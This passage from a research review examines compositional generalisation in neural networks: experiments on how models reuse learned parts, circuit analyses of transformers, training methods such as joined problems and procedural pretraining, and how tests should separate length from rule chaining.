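After 100 sentences with "hedgehog" as a subject, all three networks usually handled it as an object without having seen it in that role. One example among 24,155 was not enough. A plausible reason is that one example hardly moves the word's vector from its random starting point, so the network can't treat it like other nouns. This fits Patel and colleagues' finding that the vector for "jump" moved closer to those of other verbs as transformers learned to generalise.

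The last row of the table shows that only the transformer learned to use a noun in a sentence after seeing it in isolation, although all three networks were trained on the same data. How far a learned structure extends therefore depends on the architecture as well as the training.

### When later layers mix the parts again

A network can also receive the parts as separate inputs and then lose the separation. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes networks that receive a horizontal and a vertical coordinate in separate units and have to draw a blurred spot at that location. The training set included every horizontal and every vertical coordinate but left out spots in one region, such as the middle of the image. When given coordinates in the missing region, the networks blended remembered images that shared one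 of those coordinates, and so drew several spots in the wrong places.

Liang and colleagues measured each layer and found that the two coordinates became less separate with depth. Vegner and colleagues had warned of this kind of failure. Altering the architecture and adding a training penalty together repaired the failure, and so did choosing the training data more carefully. Both approaches forced the network to turn each coordinate into a pattern of pixels. The original failure therefore came from the combination of architecture and training.

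This is consistent with the proof by Uselis and colleagues that two partners per value are enough when image features are additive, because their proof concerns a simple classifier that reads the features directly, whereas Liang and colleagues' networks had several further layers in which to mix them. Generalisation still depends on how separately a model represents the parts. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) proves that a model must represent each image as a sum of one vector per attribute, with the vectors for different attributes at right angles, if it is to meet certain conditions. One is that its answers stay stable whichever suitable set of combinations it trained on. Current image models have this structure only partly, and those that come closer to it do better on unseen combinations.

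### Separate parts and reusable parts

A network's weights can also divide into parts that do separate tasks. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) trained image networks to find the odd one out among four pictures. In three of the pictures, one shape was inside another and touching it. A network could learn "inside" and "touching" separately or store one template for both. The researchers froze the weights and searched for a small subset that could judge "inside" but not "touching". They removed that subset and checked whether the rest could still judge "touching".

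Lepori and colleagues often found the expected pattern in image networks and in a small language model, but the results were mixed. One network that had to judge number and contact seemed to keep contact in a compact group of weights and spread number more widely. In some tests, the pattern was no clearer than in a network with random weights. They point out that a system with separate parts can fail a generalisation test for other reasons. For example, it might represent shape and colour separately but call a blue circle red because it rarely expects blue. They leave open how such structure relates to generalisation.

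Earlier experiments had suggested that separate parts may not help, partly because networks may not reuse them. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, trained networks to compute both a + b and c + d. One group of weights could have done both sums, but the networks learned addition twice. After the researchers removed the weights needed for a + b, an LSTM still got almost all of the c + d sums right but only 2% of the a + b sums. On SCAN, they found weights that were used only for particular combinations of commands, although the same rules governed other combinations.

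A network that learns addition separately for each place where it occurs cannot apply it in a new place. Standard designs can represent separate parts, and ordinary training often produces them, but neither the design nor the training does much to make a network reuse a part wherever it applies. This is a less serious fault than the one Fodor and Pylyshyn's readers often attribute to networks, and training could still correct it.

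### Inside a network that has practised

Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025), in *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, studied a transformer trained on 10,000 small invented languages in the style of MLC. It got 98% of the queries in new languages right. They traced how it answers, one attention head at a time. (A head is one of several attention operations that run side by side in a layer.) Suppose that A means red, B means blue and D means pink, and that a study example gives "A S D" the answer "pink red". The query is "B S A". The network does roughly this:

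1. It matches each colour in the study answer to a place in "A S D". Pink comes from the third place and red from the first.
2. It looks up which symbols occupy those places in the query. The third is A and the first is B.
3. It writes the colours of those symbols in that order, which gives "red blue".

This procedure works with places, so it doesn't matter which symbols fill them. To test the account, Tang and colleagues switched off the heads that carry information about places by replacing their outputs with average values. This removed that information from the vectors that guide the choice of colour. They then exchanged only the position information for A and B at an early head. The head that selects the next colour moved its attention from red to blue, as predicted. They didn't show that such an exchange controls the whole answer, because several heads do similar work and they changed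 only one pathway.

So a standard transformer can learn, through practice, a procedure that treats symbols as interchangeable. But the procedure they describe copies the pattern of one study example onto one query, with no step for applying a second function to the result of the first. If the larger MLC networks work similarly, that would help explain why Willkomm and colleagues' transformer could answer both parts of the fgf query separately but never the whole query. Nobody has traced the larger networks' circuits on such queries.

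## What follows for the design of future models?

Designers who want a network to reuse what it has learned can change its training data, its training tasks, its architecture or the way it produces answers. Each change makes sense only if a particular explanation of the failure is right, and each has a drawback.

### Training on more combinations

If networks fail because their training data contain too few combinations, the remedy is to add combinations. He and colleagues give a reason why extra practice at single steps may not be enough. Suppose a model makes mistakes on a share ε of the single steps in its training data. They prove that on a task with several steps,

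probability of a wrong final answer ≤ C · ε.

C measures how well the single-step training data covers the situations that come up in whole tasks. Each situation has a ratio, which is the average number of times it occurs in one correct run divided by its share of the single-step training data. C is the largest of these ratios. If the training data mirrored a ten-step task exactly, C would be 10, so an error rate of 1% per step would allow at most a 10% failure rate on the whole task. But if one situation comes up five times in the task and makes up only 5% of the training data, C is at least 100, and a model with the same error rate could fail every time. This problem doesn't arise in the other direction, when a model trains on whole tasks and is tested on single steps. If a mistake at the first step always ruins the answer, the model can't get first steps wrong more often than it gets whole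 tasks wrong.

Whole tasks take a lot of work to write, so *Composition-RL* makes them from existing mathematics problems. Suppose the answer to one problem is 7 and another problem contains the number 1. A language model replaces the 1 with Y and adds that Y is 6 less than the first answer. The solver now has to do the first problem before the second, and a program can still check the final answer. A set of 12,000 problems has about 144 million ordered pairs, and the paper used 199,000 of them.

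The table gives average accuracy (%) on six tests after reinforcement learning on the original problems or on the joined ones.

| Model size (weights) | Original problems | 12,000 joined problems | 199,000 joined problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 28.1 | 30.3 | 31.4 |
| 8 billion | 31.2 | 33.6 | 34.9 |
| 14 billion | 37.5 | 40.9 | 41.8 |
| 30 billion | 29.2 | 40.7 | 39.7 |

The last row probably exaggerates the benefit, because the largest model did worse than the 8-billion model after ordinary training. Most of the gain was in mathematics. The 14-billion model went from 25.7% to 31.8% on the four mathematics tests, but only from 61.1% to 61.8% on the two tests of other subjects.

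Some of the gain may have come from harder problems rather than practice at combining. During ordinary training, the smallest model soon solved about 75% of the problems on every attempt and had nothing more to learn from them. Joining two easy problems makes a harder one. Still, the same model scored only 23.4% with a method that rewrote single problems, below the original 28.1%, but 36.4% with a schedule that moved from single problems to pairs and then to triples.

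Training on combined tasks takes relatively few resources, but someone has to supply the parts to combine, and the answers have to be checkable. It also does little for skills that the training data lack. When He and colleagues gave their models problems that needed new skills, such as finding the data-structure task inside a story about clinic appointments, this training helped only modestly.

### Mixing practice with ordinary text

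If networks fail because nothing in training rewards systematic generalisation, designers can add tasks that do. Lake and Baroni suggest that a large language model could alternate between predicting the next word and practising on MLC-style episodes. The main difficulty is that these episodes are designed by hand, and Irie and Lake call producing them at scale an open challenge.

The episodes would have to vary in format as well as content. Willkomm and colleagues trained transformers with different numbers of study examples and tested them with five. A transformer trained with five got 71% of new queries right, and one trained with 25 got 25%.

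In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained language models with up to 1.3 billion weights on short strings generated by simple programs before showing them any ordinary text. The strings included balanced brackets, sorted lists and the contents of a stack after a series of additions and removals, and they added only 0.1% to 0.3% to the training data. The models then needed only 55% of the usual web text, 67% of the usual code or 86% of the usual mathematics to reach the same loss as models trained without the strings.

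Pretraining small transformers on strings of balanced brackets raised their accuracy at finding one item in a long list from 10% to 98%. The structure of the strings mattered, because the advantage disappeared when Jiang and colleagues shuffled the symbols within the strings used to pretrain their best models. The advantage also shrank sharply when they shuffled the trained weights within each layer, so it didn't come merely from a better scale for the starting weights. Different string-generating programs helped with different skills, so the designer has to choose among them.

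The result is encouraging for Lake and Baroni's proposal but doesn't test it. The generated data came before the text instead of alternating with it, and the rules stayed the same, whereas word meanings in MLC change from one episode to the next. Jiang and colleagues also measured loss and performance on ordinary tasks, not success on new combinations.

### Building in modules or symbolic parts

Designers who build in modules assume that the standard architecture has the wrong inductive bias, or that no amount of training will guarantee systematic generalisation. The specialised networks that solved SCAN show that the right structure can greatly reduce the data a network needs. They also show that specialisation can make a network less general, since the tree machine that handled new words so well did worse than a standard transformer on questions about US geography.

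A designer who doesn't know the right structure in advance has to let the network learn it. Boopathy and colleagues, citing earlier research, report that networks that learn which module to use can be unstable in training or end up relying on very few modules. They designed a learning rule to avoid this, but tested it only on small problems.

Some large models use a kind of module. In a mixture of experts, a learned router sends each symbol to a few of many small networks, called experts, and the model adds up their outputs. The 30-billion-weight model in the table above has this design. But ordinary training doesn't assign each expert a particular part of a task, and this model benefited from training on joined problems, as the other models did. So large models can have modules, but they still need suitable training.

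Willkomm and colleagues see more promise in adding symbolic constraints, structured intermediate results or a training objective that rewards checking the rules, though they say only that these could work in principle. Nobody has yet tried the more thorough separation that Eponon and colleagues propose.

### Writing steps and calling tools

Having a network write out its steps helps if it fails because it must do everything in one pass, with no place to keep an intermediate result. This method leaves the architecture unchanged and works for many kinds of task. However, each answer takes more computation, because every written symbol requires another pass, and a mistake in an early step can spoil everything after it.

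The format of the steps can also reduce accuracy. In preliminary tests, He and colleagues found that their models' final answers were less accurate when the models had to report intermediate results or answer in a fixed, machine-readable format. They also found that models taught the steps from worked solutions did well on problems of the sizes they had practised but much worse on larger ones, whereas reinforcement learning carried over better.

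Exact tools remove errors from the operations the model delegates to them. In the strongest result of this kind, GPT-5.4 went from solving 2 of 80 Brainfuck problems to solving 79 once it could run programs and write its own generators. The model still has to choose the right tool and give it the right inputs, which also requires combining parts.

He and colleagues ran a small pilot with a four-billion-weight model on a public benchmark in which the model turns a user's request into one or more function calls. Training on single calls didn't carry over well to requests that need several, but training on several calls gave good results on both kinds of request. A model with tools therefore still needs training on combinations.

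### How the aim decides between them

If the goal is high average performance, the evidence favours training models on varied combinations and letting them write out intermediate steps and use tools. These methods work with the standard transformer, and an occasional failure on an unusual combination lowers the average very little.

A model that learned from as little data as a child gets could not rely on sheer volume for wider coverage. A trillion-word training set has at least 10,000 times as many words as a person needs to learn a language. Jiang and colleagues' best saving nearly halves the text needed, which is very little compared with this gap. The model would need a better inductive bias, which could come from its architecture or from earlier practice.

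Griffiths and colleagues point out that large language models also learn from computer code and from programs that check their reasoning, which is quite unlike a child's experience. Children do meet symbolic systems at school, but nobody knows how much such experience a network needs, or whether a different kind of training would work as well. If the aim is a model that learns as children do, the number of examples it needs to reach a given score is a better measure than accuracy. Russin and colleagues mention this number as another way to define compositional ability.

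Guaranteeing that a model always applies a rule is harder still. A model that gets 99.9% of steps right, with independent errors, completes only 37% of chains of a thousand steps. More practice won't close this gap if practising a combination only makes that one structure familiar, as Willkomm and colleagues argue of fgf.

Symbols alone don't guarantee systematic generalisation either. Eponon and colleagues recount Kenneth Aizawa's argument that even a grammar that can apply its rules to their own output guarantees only some related thoughts. A system that can represent a sentence S may also be able to represent "not S" and "not not S", yet it may be able to represent "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". The guarantee comes from a particular program with the right rules. An engineer who needs the guarantee should therefore have a verified program carry out the rule, though the guarantee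 doesn't cover the network's decision about when to call the program.

### Testing for the right thing

Developers have to choose settings for any design, and Csordás and colleagues recommended using a validation set of new combinations for this, along with a separate, harder test. Because Keysers and colleagues worried about tuning a network to one kind of novelty, it would be sensible for the final test to differ from the training data in a way that the validation set does not.

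An average score can also hide which ability is missing. Willkomm and colleagues found that the four kinds of query on which both their networks exceeded 90% made up 74.2% of MLC's validation queries, so the easiest kinds dominated the total. They recommend separate tests for separate abilities. In MLC's case, that means at least these:

- Length. The transformer's accuracy fell from 64.5% on queries of eight words, the longest it had practised, to 16.3% on nine and below 1% on ten, even though the answers stayed within the practised length.
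- Rule form. The tests with function words in a new place or with three arguments are examples.
- Rule chaining. The tester asks for each part of a chain and then for the whole, as in the fgf test, and tries the functions in different orders. When the study examples showed two functions combined in only one order, the transformer's accuracy on the other order was 84–87% under one rule of precedence and 5–12% under the opposite rule.

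Longer problems usually have more parts, so tests can easily confuse length with chaining. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* separates the two in Countdown puzzles by the shape of each solution. For example, ((8 − 2) × 3) + 1 and 1 + (3 × (8 − 2)) are nested equally deeply but branch in opposite directions. During training, the models learned shallow, balanced shapes before deep, lopsided ones. Even at the same depth, they remained unreliable on shapes that branch to the right. A test that only counted the numbers in each puzzle would have missed this.

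Willkomm and colleagues rank evidence in three levels. Benchmark scores are the weakest, controlled changes like those above are stronger, and the strongest is an explicit grammar, which they would want researchers to recover from a network's internal states. Either of the first two levels is enough to reveal a failure.

Griffiths and colleagues call for comparing people and language models on tasks that are unlike the models' training data and that put the two on roughly equal terms. They want researchers to compare errors, reaction times and stated reasons as well as accuracy.

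### What researchers expect

In 2024, McCurdy, Soulos and colleagues surveyed researchers in the field for *Toward Compositional Behavior in Neural Models*. The respondents broadly agreed that current models had not solved the problem, and doubted that scale alone would solve it. They were split on what to do instead. Models have improved a great deal since, but their training has changed along with their size, so we can't tell from the improvement whether the respondents were right about scale.

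Researchers remain split in newer position statements. Griffiths and colleagues credit recent progress to scale together with the right incentives and practice, but they accept that new architectures may be needed if current ones require too much data. Irie and Lake suggest larger models and more varied practice.

Willkomm and colleagues don't expect wider practice to guarantee systematic generalisation, and they look to systems that combine networks with symbolic parts. Eponon and colleagues expect only a different architecture to solve the problem. Part of their disagreement with Irie and Lake is about aims, because a network could meet Irie and Lake's standard by handling a wide range of problems well without giving the guarantee the other two groups want. The rest can be tested by experiment. Willkomm and colleagues propose training on a wider range of invented languages and checking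 whether the failure on chains of rules disappears, stays at the same chain length or moves to longer chains.
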